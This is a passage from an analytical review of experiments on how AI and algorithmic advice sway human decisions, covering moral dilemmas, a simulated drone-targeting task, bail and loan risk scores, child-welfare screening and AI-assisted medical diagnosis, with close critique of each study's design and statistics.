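Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared an AI system's influence with pressure from a group. They divided 165 people in Russia into four groups and asked them to rate actions in 18 moral dilemmas from 1 ("completely unacceptable") to 5 ("absolutely necessary"). In 12 of the dilemmas, three of the groups first heard scripted answers that went against common moral norms. One group heard them from six actors who posed as participants on a video call. Another heard short answers from a synthesised voice presented as an AI system. The third heard the same kind of voice add one or two sentences of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. The control group heard no answers.

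Venerina and colleagues measured conformity by the average distance between participants' ratings and a set of reference answers, so a smaller distance means more conformity. The average distance was 1.12 points with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. They conclude that an AI that gives reasons influences people about as much as a human majority does.

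The paper leaves it unclear whether the numbers support this. It says the reference answers came from the control group, in which case a small distance would mean that people had resisted the scripted answers. It also says the scripted answers were based on moral rules, but later concludes that the AI's reasoning moved people towards weighing outcomes. The reasons probably affected the ratings somewhat, but the direction is unclear. There was no reliable difference between the human majority and the reasoning AI (p = 0.60), but with only about 41 people in each group, this does not show that their influence was equal.

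Participants answered each question aloud and then again on a private form. With the human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, which suggests that many people were only going along with the group. The figure was 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% with the AI that gave none. Venerina and colleagues infer that the reasons changed people's minds. However, the two answers would also match if people had kept their original opinion, which is how the researchers explain the match with the AI that gave no reasons.

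In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), participants found AI recommendations with good reasons no more persuasive than recommendations with no reasons. Obviously absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. The study used everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others, which people are more likely to take to a chatbot than trolley problems.

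Landes and colleagues distinguish *deferring* to an adviser, which means believing something because the adviser said it, from judging the adviser's reasons for oneself. In another of their studies, participants first saw a language model give either appropriate advice or irrelevant, unsuitable advice. The quality of this earlier advice made no difference to how persuasive they found the model's later recommendations. If people had been deferring because they thought the model was reliable, its earlier advice should have mattered. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether each piece of advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. People who do this would reject nonsense but accept either side of ChatGPT's contradictory advice.

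### Choosing an adviser with the same values

People may also look for an adviser whose reasons they already like. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. In one dilemma, the user must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who puts caring for others above achievement, the replies were:

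- Go to the party, because being there shows that you care.
- Go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation.
- Stay at home, because looking after a friendship also means not overstretching yourself.

Participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar decision. In 40% of cases they picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, in 31% the one that matched both their values and their decision, and in 29% the one that matched only their decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome an alternative if it appeals to something they care about.

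This preference could protect people from flattery, since they did not simply choose the adviser that agreed with them most. It could also make them easier to mislead, because an adviser can leave someone's priorities alone and change only her factual belief about which option serves those priorities, for example by persuading her that missing the party will help the friendship. But the study did not test whether anyone changed their mind. Park and colleagues also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking, so some participants who seemed to want an opposing view may already have wanted to stay at home.

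The preference did not carry over when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing the advisers' replies. Participants also declined all three advisers more often as the adviser's role grew, in 12% of cases when it would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. For consulting and drafting, people with stronger preferences between the competing values declined more often. All the tasks were hypothetical.

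### A robot that disagreed at random

Random output had a much larger effect when people had to identify a supposed enemy. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory, mostly students, and then with 423 people online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.

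A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participants. It had told them that it could process such images but could make mistakes. In fact, it did not process the images, and it disagreed in half the trials regardless of who was right. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They never found out whether they had been correct.

| Result | Laboratory | Online |
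|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Online, participants' accuracy after a disagreement fell below chance. This can happen because their first answers were usually right. A robot that randomly contradicts someone who is right 65% of the time will be wrong in about 65% of their disagreements.

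The robot also influenced people when it agreed with them. In both experiments, participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement was not evidence that they were right. Counting only changed answers would miss this effect.

The robot's appearance had little effect. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot influenced decisions no more than a projected one. Online, people reversed 67.9% of their answers when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine displayed its disagreement as text.

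Holbrook and colleagues describe these results as a strong tendency to overtrust AI. They point out that people might have concluded that a robot which disagreed half the time was faulty. However, two independent observers who are each right 72% of the time will disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

chance of disagreement = 2 × 0.72 × 0.28 ≈ 0.40

That is about five trials in 12, and this robot disagreed in six. Without feedback, participants could not have told it apart from a partner as good as themselves.

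If the robot had been as accurate as the participants, then when they disagreed, both answers would have been equally likely to be right, and reversing half the time would not have reduced participants' accuracy. If the robot had been more accurate, they should have reversed every time. Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.85. Given those ratings, reversing two-thirds of their answers was reasonable. But they had little basis for rating the robot so highly, since they had only its own description and one practice trial, in which the researchers had programmed it to agree.

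The robot also had advantages over the AI in the kidney studies. It answered the question participants were trying to settle, and that question had a correct answer that a machine might plausibly know. The AI in the kidney studies made statements about the participants, not about which patient should live.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. It tested memory more than the ability to interpret an uncertain image, because nothing in the photograph showed who was on the ground. The researchers also set the difficulty so that participants would be neither very sure nor completely unsure. In the laboratory, participants who kept their answer despite a disagreement were initially 66% confident on average, compared with 49% for those who reversed. An easier task would probably have produced fewer reversals, so the rates of 58% and 67% depend partly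 on the difficulty the researchers chose.

Nobody's life was at stake, and the researchers did not recruit people with military expertise. Participants said they took the task seriously, though, and they were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study with military cadets, also reports changes in moral judgments after advice, but the cadets faced only one kind of dilemma and the advice had fixed content. In real operations, stress might leave people less able to question a machine, while training and a second source of information might help them resist its influence.

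The result applies best to decisions where someone has only a brief impression, cannot check it and never learns whether they were right. A guard who glimpsed a face for less than a second and has no recording is in much the same position as these participants. The result applies less well to an analyst who can enlarge the image, compare it with yesterday's and ask a colleague.

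## Risk scores and the weight given to risk in bail, loan and child welfare decisions

The AI statements in the kidney experiments contained no information. Officials more often see a risk score, which usually contains some evidence about what a person will do. A judge who sees a score that puts a defendant's chance of missing his trial at 60% may have good reason to change her own estimate. But the score doesn't measure how much a missed trial matters compared with weeks in jail for someone no court has convicted. If seeing the score also leads her to give risk more weight, it has changed her priorities without giving her a reason.

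In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether seeing risk scores changes how much weight people give to risk in their decisions. Their 2,140 participants were US residents recruited online, not judges or loan officers.

### Predicting risk and deciding what to do about it

After an arrest in the United States, a court must release the defendant or hold him until his trial. Green and Chen divide this decision into two steps. The judge first predicts how likely the defendant is to miss his trial or be arrested again if she releases him, then weighs that risk against his liberty, his chance to prepare a defence and the hardship for his family. The prediction can be checked against what later happens, but how to weigh the risk is a question of policy. Supporters of risk scores usually assume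 that a score improves the prediction without changing how the judge weighs the risk.

Comparing decisions made with and without a risk score cannot show whether the score changed people's estimate of the risk or the weight they gave it, because both changes can lead to the same decision. For example, either change could explain the results of an experiment cited by Green and Chen, in which 83 law students chose longer sentences for a high-risk defendant, and shorter ones for a low-risk defendant, when they saw a risk score.

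Green and Chen had some participants estimate risk and others make decisions. Asking each person to do both could have hidden the effect, because a question about risk makes people think about risk, even if they see no score.

### Four groups and one equation

About half the participants worked on bail and the rest on government loans for home improvements. A loan officer wants to avoid defaults, but the loans exist to help people on low incomes. The researchers built a risk score for each setting from past cases. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who did not, the bail score ranks the first as riskier about 67% of the time. The equivalent figure for the loan score is 69%, and both scores are about as accurate as tools in real use.

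In each setting, participants read short profiles of defendants or loan applicants, and the researchers randomly chose who would also see the score. They then randomly assigned a quarter of each group to estimate risk and three-quarters to make decisions. The estimators judged 40 people each and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The others each decided whether to detain or release 30 defendants, or whether to reject or approve 30 loans. The score was a percentage and came with no recommended decision.

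Green and Chen did not know how risky each decision-maker thought a defendant was. They used the average estimate that other participants had given for the same defendant, under the same condition. For a decision made with the score, they averaged the estimates made with the score. Each average came from about 18 people. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds of detention or rejection = *a* + *b* × risk + *c* × score + *d* × risk × score

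The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of detention or rejection divided by the chance of release or approval. "Risk" is the average estimate in units of ten percentage points, and "score" is 1 if participants saw the score and 0 if not. The full model also allows for differences between participants, between cases, and between early and late decisions.

- *a* and *b* describe people who saw no score. *a* sets how often they decide against someone with no perceived risk, and *b* is the effect of each extra ten points of risk.
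- *c* is the change at zero risk when people see the score. If *c* is positive and *d* is zero, people become harsher at every level of risk.
- *d* is the change in the effect of each extra ten points. If *d* is positive, people become more sensitive to differences in risk.

If the score changed only people's estimates of risk, *c* and *d* would both be zero. People who thought a defendant equally risky would treat him the same way, whether or not they had seen the score.

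### Steeper bail decisions and harsher loan decisions

The score changed the curve in both settings. The fitted equation gives these chances of an unfavourable decision:

| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, with score | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
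| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

In the bail setting, *a* was −2.74, *b* was 0.60, *c* was −1.14 and *d* was 0.27. For a defendant with a perceived risk of 60%, the log-odds of detention without the score are −2.74 + 0.60 × 6 = 0.86, or a 70% chance. With the score, they are 0.86 − 1.14 + 0.27 × 6 = 1.34, or a 79% chance. Participants who saw the score were more lenient towards defendants they thought safe and harsher towards those they thought risky.

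In the loan setting, *c* was 0.74 and *d* was close to zero, so seeing the score roughly doubled the odds of rejection at any given level of perceived risk.

Participants' estimates became more accurate in both settings. The average estimate for defendants fell slightly, from 40.6% to 38.9%, and the share detained fell from 44.5% to 42.1%. The average estimate for loan applicants fell much further, from 38.5% to 24.3%, but stayed above their actual default rate of 15.3%. Despite these lower estimates, participants rejected 23.1% of loan applications with the score, compared with 22.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

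### What the headline figures measure

In simulations, Green and Chen found that the change in how people weighed risk increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percentage points and reduced government aid by 8.3 percentage points.

Green and Chen's simulations compare two situations. In the first, the score changes people's estimates of risk and also how they turn those estimates into decisions, as the experiment suggested. In the second, it changes only their estimates. Nobody in the experiment was in the second situation, so they combined the estimates of people who saw the score with the decision rule of people who did not. They applied the fitted models to more than 4,000 further defendants and a similar number of loan applicants.

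The gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants was 5.6 percentage points when only estimates changed and 7.5 points, about a third larger, when the decision rule changed too. The new rule reduced detention for both groups, but the gap grew because the reduction was larger for white defendants (4.9 points) than for Black defendants (3.0 points).

Green and Chen report that the gap rose from 8.8 to 10.4 points in the experiment. Their average detention rates for each group imply a smaller rise, from 9.0 to 9.6 points, perhaps because the two calculations weight defendants differently.

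The simulated rejection rate for loans was 22.2% without a risk score. Seeing the score lowered participants' estimates of risk, which alone would have cut the rate to 14.9%. But the score also changed how they acted on those estimates, and with both changes the rate was 23.2%, about one point higher than with no score. Rejections would therefore have been 8.3 points lower if participants had acted on their lower estimates as people without the score would have.

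### Whether people only agreed more about risk

The conclusion that priorities changed depends on using other people's average risk estimate in place of the decision-maker's own. That substitution could produce a steeper bail curve even if nobody's priorities changed. Green and Chen do not make this argument, which is an inference from the experiment's design.

Suppose everyone detains a defendant if their own estimate of his risk is above 50%. For one defendant, the estimates follow a bell curve with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 22 points, so about 68% of people detain him. If everyone then sees a risk score, and this halves the standard deviation to 11 points but leaves the average unchanged, about 82% detain him. For a defendant with an average estimate of 40%, the same change reduces detention from about 32% to 18%. The detention rate now rises more steeply with the average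 estimate, although everyone still applies the same 50% rule.

The bail results fit this pattern. More uniform estimates should make the two curves cross near the point where people detain about half of defendants. The fitted curves cross at a perceived risk of about 42%, where the detention rate is about 45%. Seeing the same number could plausibly bring people's estimates closer together.

Green and Chen report that estimates for the same person had an average standard deviation of about 22 points, but they do not compare the spread with and without the score. In an earlier experiment on bail predictions, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they found that a score influenced the whole distribution of estimates, not just the average. The score may have narrowed the spread, but this finding does not establish that it did.

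In the 2021 paper, Green and Chen consider a related objection, that the score made people more confident in their estimates. They reply that participants who saw the score did not report more confidence, and that greater confidence would in any case make risk count for more in decisions. Neither reply answers the argument about uniformity, because people can agree more closely without feeling surer, and in the example above nobody gives risk more weight. Their model allows for some participants being harsher in general, which would account for some of the variation, but it does not allow for disagreements about particular defendants.

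More uniform estimates explain the loan results less well. Most applicants had well under a 50% chance of rejection, so more uniform estimates should have led to fewer rejections among them. But rejections rose at every level of perceived risk. Even at zero perceived risk, the fitted chance of rejection doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%.

### Whether the people deciding on loans used the score

A different objection does fit the loan results. People who estimated risk earned a bonus for accuracy, which gave them a reason to study the score, but people who made decisions received no such bonus. If the decision-makers paid less attention to the score, their estimates may have stayed well above the 24.3% average that the equation assigned to them. They would then seem to be rejecting safe applicants when they still thought those applicants were risky.

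Green and Chen accept that the score may have influenced participants who made decisions less than those who estimated risk, but they argue that this cannot explain the results. When participants saw the score, almost half of the applicants whose average risk estimate fell were rejected more often. For these applicants, they argue, the score would have to have lowered the risk estimates of one group of participants and raised those of the other.

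This reply is weaker than it looks because each applicant's rejection rate is based on only about 40 decisions in each condition, so it would vary by several points by chance. If decision-makers had ignored the score, about half of the rates would have risen and half would have fallen.

Participants seem to have used the score at least to compare applicants, since those whose average estimate fell most tended to do better than the others. Participants may also have started with a rough number of applications to reject and kept to it when everyone looked safer. That would explain why the overall rejection rate barely changed, without anyone having become more averse to risk.

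After the task, participants divided 100 points between the considerations that a judge or loan officer should weigh. People who had seen the loan score gave 39.3 points to the likelihood of repayment, compared with 41.0 among those who had not, and there was no reliable difference in either the loan or the bail setting. Participants who had seen a score also expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. Green and Chen conclude that people did not notice the change in how they decided, but people whose priorities had not changed could have given the same answers.

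### When giving risk more weight is an error

Even if the score did lead participants to give risk more weight, the new weight may be closer to official policy. Suppose a hospital's rule is to see the most urgent patients first, but its nurses partly follow the order of arrival. A score that leads them to follow urgency more closely brings them closer to the rule. The law on bail requires judges to consider both risk and liberty but sets no exact balance between them, so the experiment cannot show which of the two bail curves is better. With the score, participants detained fewer people and their decisions matched the defendants' later behaviour slightly more often, but they treated Black and white defendants less equally.

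A more reliable estimate can also deserve more weight. Someone who guesses from the clouds that rain is likely may leave her umbrella at home because she doesn't trust her guess, but take it when a good forecast gives the same chance of rain. She minds getting wet equally in both cases. Some participants may have treated the bail score in this way. Green and Chen object that the effect on defendants is the same whatever the reason. That matters for public policy, but a person who gives more weight to better evidence has good grounds for doing so.

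This defence does not work for the loans. An officer who becomes surer that an applicant is low-risk has more reason to approve the loan. The score also contained no information about how much a default costs the government or how much a repaired roof helps a family. If people who saw the score did demand a lower risk before approving a loan, it influenced them without good grounds.

### How judges respond to scores

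The participants in these experiments had no training, no colleagues to consult and no responsibility for the result. Green and Chen argue that experiments like theirs can reveal possible problems before a government adopts a tool, but stress that judges and loan officers may behave differently.

Evidence from courts suggests that judges often do not follow risk scores closely. Kentucky has required the scores in bail decisions since 2011. According to an analysis summarised in *Disparate Interactions*, the tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants. The share released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back towards its old level.

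That analysis found no effect on racial disparities, but another study of Kentucky, cited in *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), found that they increased. Judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. A score can therefore widen a racial gap without making people give risk more weight overall, if they follow it more for some defendants than for others. Similarly, when lay participants in *Disparate Interactions* predicted risk, scores that suggested a higher risk influenced them about 26% more strongly if the defendant was Black.

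Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania about a tool introduced in 2020 to help with sentencing. Nearly all ignored it, and five called it "useless" or "worthless". Only two said they consulted it regularly, and neither could remember a case in which it had changed what they did.

However, the tool did not show the judges a risk score, so they were not resisting one. The state's sentencing commission had removed the score from the judges' form after years of public criticism. The tool displayed "Additional Information" for low-risk and high-risk defendants and "NA" for the rest. The first label was a suggestion to order a background report, which many judges either always ordered or found unhelpful. Several judges did not know where on the form to find the tool's output, and one did not believe that the county used such a tool.

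Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview. She expects that those who agreed knew more about risk tools than most judges, which makes their lack of interest more striking. The commission's data also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports. But the interviews provide little evidence about how judges would react to a clear number, because advice can't change judges' priorities if they don't notice it.

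### Call screeners who saw wrong scores

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on official records, for the chance that a child will be the subject of another call or be removed from home. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the system flags the case for investigation, and a worker who wants to close it needs a supervisor's approval.

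A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated what the scores should have been and compared both versions with the workers' decisions.

The workers did not always follow the scores. They investigated 66% of all cases the system flagged, compared with 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Later visits supported these choices, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

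The workers could correct the errors because they had heard the call and could look up the original records, which were often right when the score was wrong. They had also learned to do the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether newer staff would do as well.

The workers investigated 57% of the wrongly flagged cases, compared with about 45% of cases overall, so the flag may still have influenced some decisions. It may have persuaded the workers, or the need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from closing cases. But many errors in the scores were small, so some of these families may have been at fairly high risk anyway. Nobody knows what the workers would have done with the same cases if there had been no flag.

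The tool also changed which families the workers investigated. The investigation rate stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it can afford. But the workers chose more high-scoring cases and fewer low-scoring ones than before. This resembles the steeper curve in the bail experiment, and it has the same two possible explanations. The workers may have given more weight to the kind of risk the score measures, or they may have learned which families were at risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues had no record of the workers' own estimates of risk, so they could not separate the two.

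In Allegheny County, the change did not increase racial disparities. The share of cases investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children.

### Caseworkers who saw the score last

Transcripts of meetings can show how officials reasoned, which their decisions alone do not. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect. The county had randomly chosen some teams to see a new score, from 1 to 20, for the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years. These teams looked at the score only after discussing the report and reaching a first view.

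The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores on the 1 to 20 scale but disregarded those in the middle. One called a score of 12 "a very neutral number", and another called middling scores "useless". Disregarding them was partly reasonable, because the chance of removal differed little between middling scores, but a middling score is still informative to someone who expected an extreme one. The caseworkers also ignored the percentages displayed beside the scores. One undecided team thought a score of 8 matched their uncertainty, although any score below 9 meant a chance of removal of less than 5%.

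Caseworkers accepted scores that agreed with their view, and Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned one. When a score disagreed, the caseworkers looked for reasons to discount it. Some reasons were good, such as that the score took no account of the new report and so could not reflect an injury a teacher had just described. Others were mistaken, such as the belief that the score included the parents' criminal records. Questioning only the scores that disagree with them protects people from being misled, but it also makes them less likely to learn from a score that is right.

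Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports in which a score changed the decision. Both times the team had planned to take no further action but did more after seeing a high score. In one, a score of 16 led a caseworker to reconsider whether a child's cuts could have an innocent explanation. In the other, a score of 20 led the team to alert colleagues who were already handling another report about the same child. Both scores gave the teams some reason to think again, so neither case clearly shows a score changing a decision without good grounds.

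Across the reports, the scores had no significant association with the decisions (p = 0.72), but the margin of error is wide enough that the odds of an investigation could still be about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1.

Seeing the score late probably helped the caseworkers keep their own view. Participants in Green and Chen's bail and loan experiment saw the score together with the profile, before they had formed an opinion. In Douglas County, caseworkers saw the score after their team had agreed on an opinion. A rule formed beforehand may have protected people in the first kidney study in a similar way. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new.

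The meetings were part of a larger randomised trial, which Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published in 2025. In Eiermann and colleagues' summary, caseworkers who saw the scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases but no less likely to dismiss low-risk ones. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that caseworkers may worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family unnecessarily. Caseworkers may already have had that worry and used the score only to decide where to apply it, or the score may have made the worry stronger.

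## Wrong AI suggestions in medical diagnosis

Risk scores can change how officials weigh risk as well as how much risk they think there is, and researchers have trouble telling the two effects apart. Medical diagnosis is easier to study because it mostly concerns factual beliefs, and a biopsy or later scan can often show what was wrong with the patient. But researchers also need to know how doctors would have done without AI to work out how many mistakes a wrong AI suggestion causes, and some of the main experiments did not measure this.

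### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). The radiologists assigned each one a category on BI-RADS (the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), a standard scale on which a higher category generally means a stronger suspicion of cancer. With each image they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

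| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Correct ratings across the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced radiologists scored lower than that, and the very experienced ones scored about the same.

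The inexperienced group also seems to have had little idea which suggestions to reject. They departed from 20.3% of the right suggestions and corrected 19.8% of the wrong ones. They may have rejected more than 19.8% of the wrong ones, because a radiologist could reject a wrong category and then choose another wrong one. The very experienced group departed from 17.7% of the right suggestions but corrected 45.5% of the wrong ones, so their own reading of the image helped them choose. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias towards the suggestion, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2.

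Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, writes that accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists. But 79.7% is their accuracy with correct AI suggestions, not their accuracy alone. Diagnostic Imaging reports that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that their design lacked this unaided baseline. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time alone, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. Each radiologist also read different mammograms with correct suggestions than with wrong ones, so a difference in difficulty may explain some of the drop.

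### What ten correct suggestions justify

The first ten suggestions gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, if they could tell the suggestions were right. A system that is 70% accurate would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time. If every level of accuracy is equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 92%, that the next suggestion is right.

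Suppose the question is simply whether a patient needs a biopsy, and a radiologist who is right 80% of the time disagrees with the AI. One of them must be right and the other wrong. If their errors are unrelated and she puts the AI's accuracy at 92%, then:

chance that the AI is right = (0.92 × 0.20) / (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) ≈ 0.74

She should usually defer. But the suggestions were 70% accurate in the main test, and at that accuracy the answer drops to about 37%, so she should usually keep her own view. The researchers' choice of ten correct examples could therefore make deference reasonable when it would otherwise have been a mistake.

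However, her 80% accuracy is an average over all images, and some are much clearer than others. If this image shows features that she reads correctly 95% of the time, the chance that the AI is right falls to about 38%, even if she still puts its general accuracy at 92%. Deferring to the AI on such an image would be spurious influence, because what she sees in it is better evidence than the AI's record. Dratsch and colleagues did not ask the radiologists for a first opinion before showing the suggestion, so nobody can tell how many of the errors were of this kind.

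The very experienced radiologists made fewer errors, but their errors are in one way stronger evidence of spurious influence. They were the most skilled at interpreting the images, and they still rated fewer than half of these mammograms correctly.

Asking doctors why they changed their minds can help separate good reasons from bad ones. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave reasons for revising their ratings after seeing AI output. Their reasons for changing a category were fairly evenly split between a finding they had overlooked, greater trust in the AI than in their own judgment, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A resident who looks again and sees a missed lump has evidence from the image as well as the AI output.

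Doctors may follow wrong advice from a person as readily as wrong advice from an AI system. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### How accurate the AI must be to help

An AI system can mislead doctors on some cases and still improve their work overall. Let *q* be the share of cases on which the AI is right, and assume again that an inexperienced radiologist is right 60% of the time alone. With the percentages that Dratsch and colleagues found, her accuracy with the AI equals her accuracy without it when:

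79.7*q* + 19.8(1 − *q*) = 60

*q* = (60 − 19.8) / (79.7 − 19.8) ≈ 0.67

The AI has to be right in about 67% of cases to improve this radiologist's overall accuracy. The simulated system was right in 70% of cases in the main test, so it would have helped her slightly. If she were right 70% of the time alone, the AI would have to be right in 84% of cases. For a very experienced radiologist who is right 75% of the time alone, the threshold is about 80%.

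These thresholds depend on radiologists responding the same way to a system with a different error rate, but people who keep catching a system's mistakes may start to check it more carefully. The calculation also counts every error equally, although missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a study with an unusually high share of cancers, AI support reduced sensitivity (the share of cancers that radiologists caught) by 7%, but raised specificity (the share of healthy women they cleared) by 28% and cut reading time by 38%. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much each kind of error matters. The radiologists may have become better at recognising healthy breasts, or they may have started to require stronger evidence before flagging a possible cancer.

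In real screening, the benefits of AI support can clearly outweigh the harms. Sánchez summarises the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which compared AI-supported reading with standard reading by two radiologists in 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial measured the whole screening process, not how radiologists reacted when the AI was wrong, so some of them may still have followed wrong suggestions.

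### Comparisons with unaided readers

Some smaller studies did measure how doctors perform without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries), once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there.

Without AI, inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, but with the false marks they did so in only 7. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. Some of the false marks were on harmless variations in the shape of an artery, which experts may have learned to recognise. But with so few readers, one unusually careful or careless person could change a group's result considerably.

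A larger simulated study of 223 health professionals also measured their accuracy without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below this baseline, while correct ones improved it a great deal.

AI can also mislead by failing to mark something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time.

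The missing marks were some evidence against cancer, because cancer is less likely in an area that a good system leaves unmarked. But these readers seem to have changed how they searched as well as how they interpreted what they saw. A radiologist who never looks at a suspicious area cannot weigh it against the AI's output. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary screening.

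### Wrong advice from language models

Language models can suggest a diagnosis for almost any description of a patient and give reasons for it. Early tests found that doctors gained little from them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave a random subset of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. According to Sánchez's summary, the median score was 76% for physicians with access and 74% for the others, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Bad advice may still influence doctors who don't benefit from good advice, and Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested this in Pakistan between June and August 2025.

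*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could optionally consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

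Three physicians graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Scores for the single most likely diagnosis were 90.5% and 76.1% respectively. A clinically reasonable alternative earned half marks, according to the trial's entry on MedPath, so these scores are not simply the share of diagnoses that were correct.

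The averages cover all six cases, but only three included wrong advice. If the wrong advice affected only those three, the adjusted difference on them was about 28 points, and it was probably larger among physicians who consulted ChatGPT. Like the mammography experiment, the trial had no group without AI, so the difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the correct advice that the other group received. Qazi and colleagues conclude that flawed advice worsened the physicians' performance, but physicians working alone might also have scored below 84.9%.

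Wrong advice still influenced physicians in the trial after 20 hours of training. Because every participant had received the training, the trial cannot show whether it helped. As Sánchez points out, untrained physicians might have done worse.

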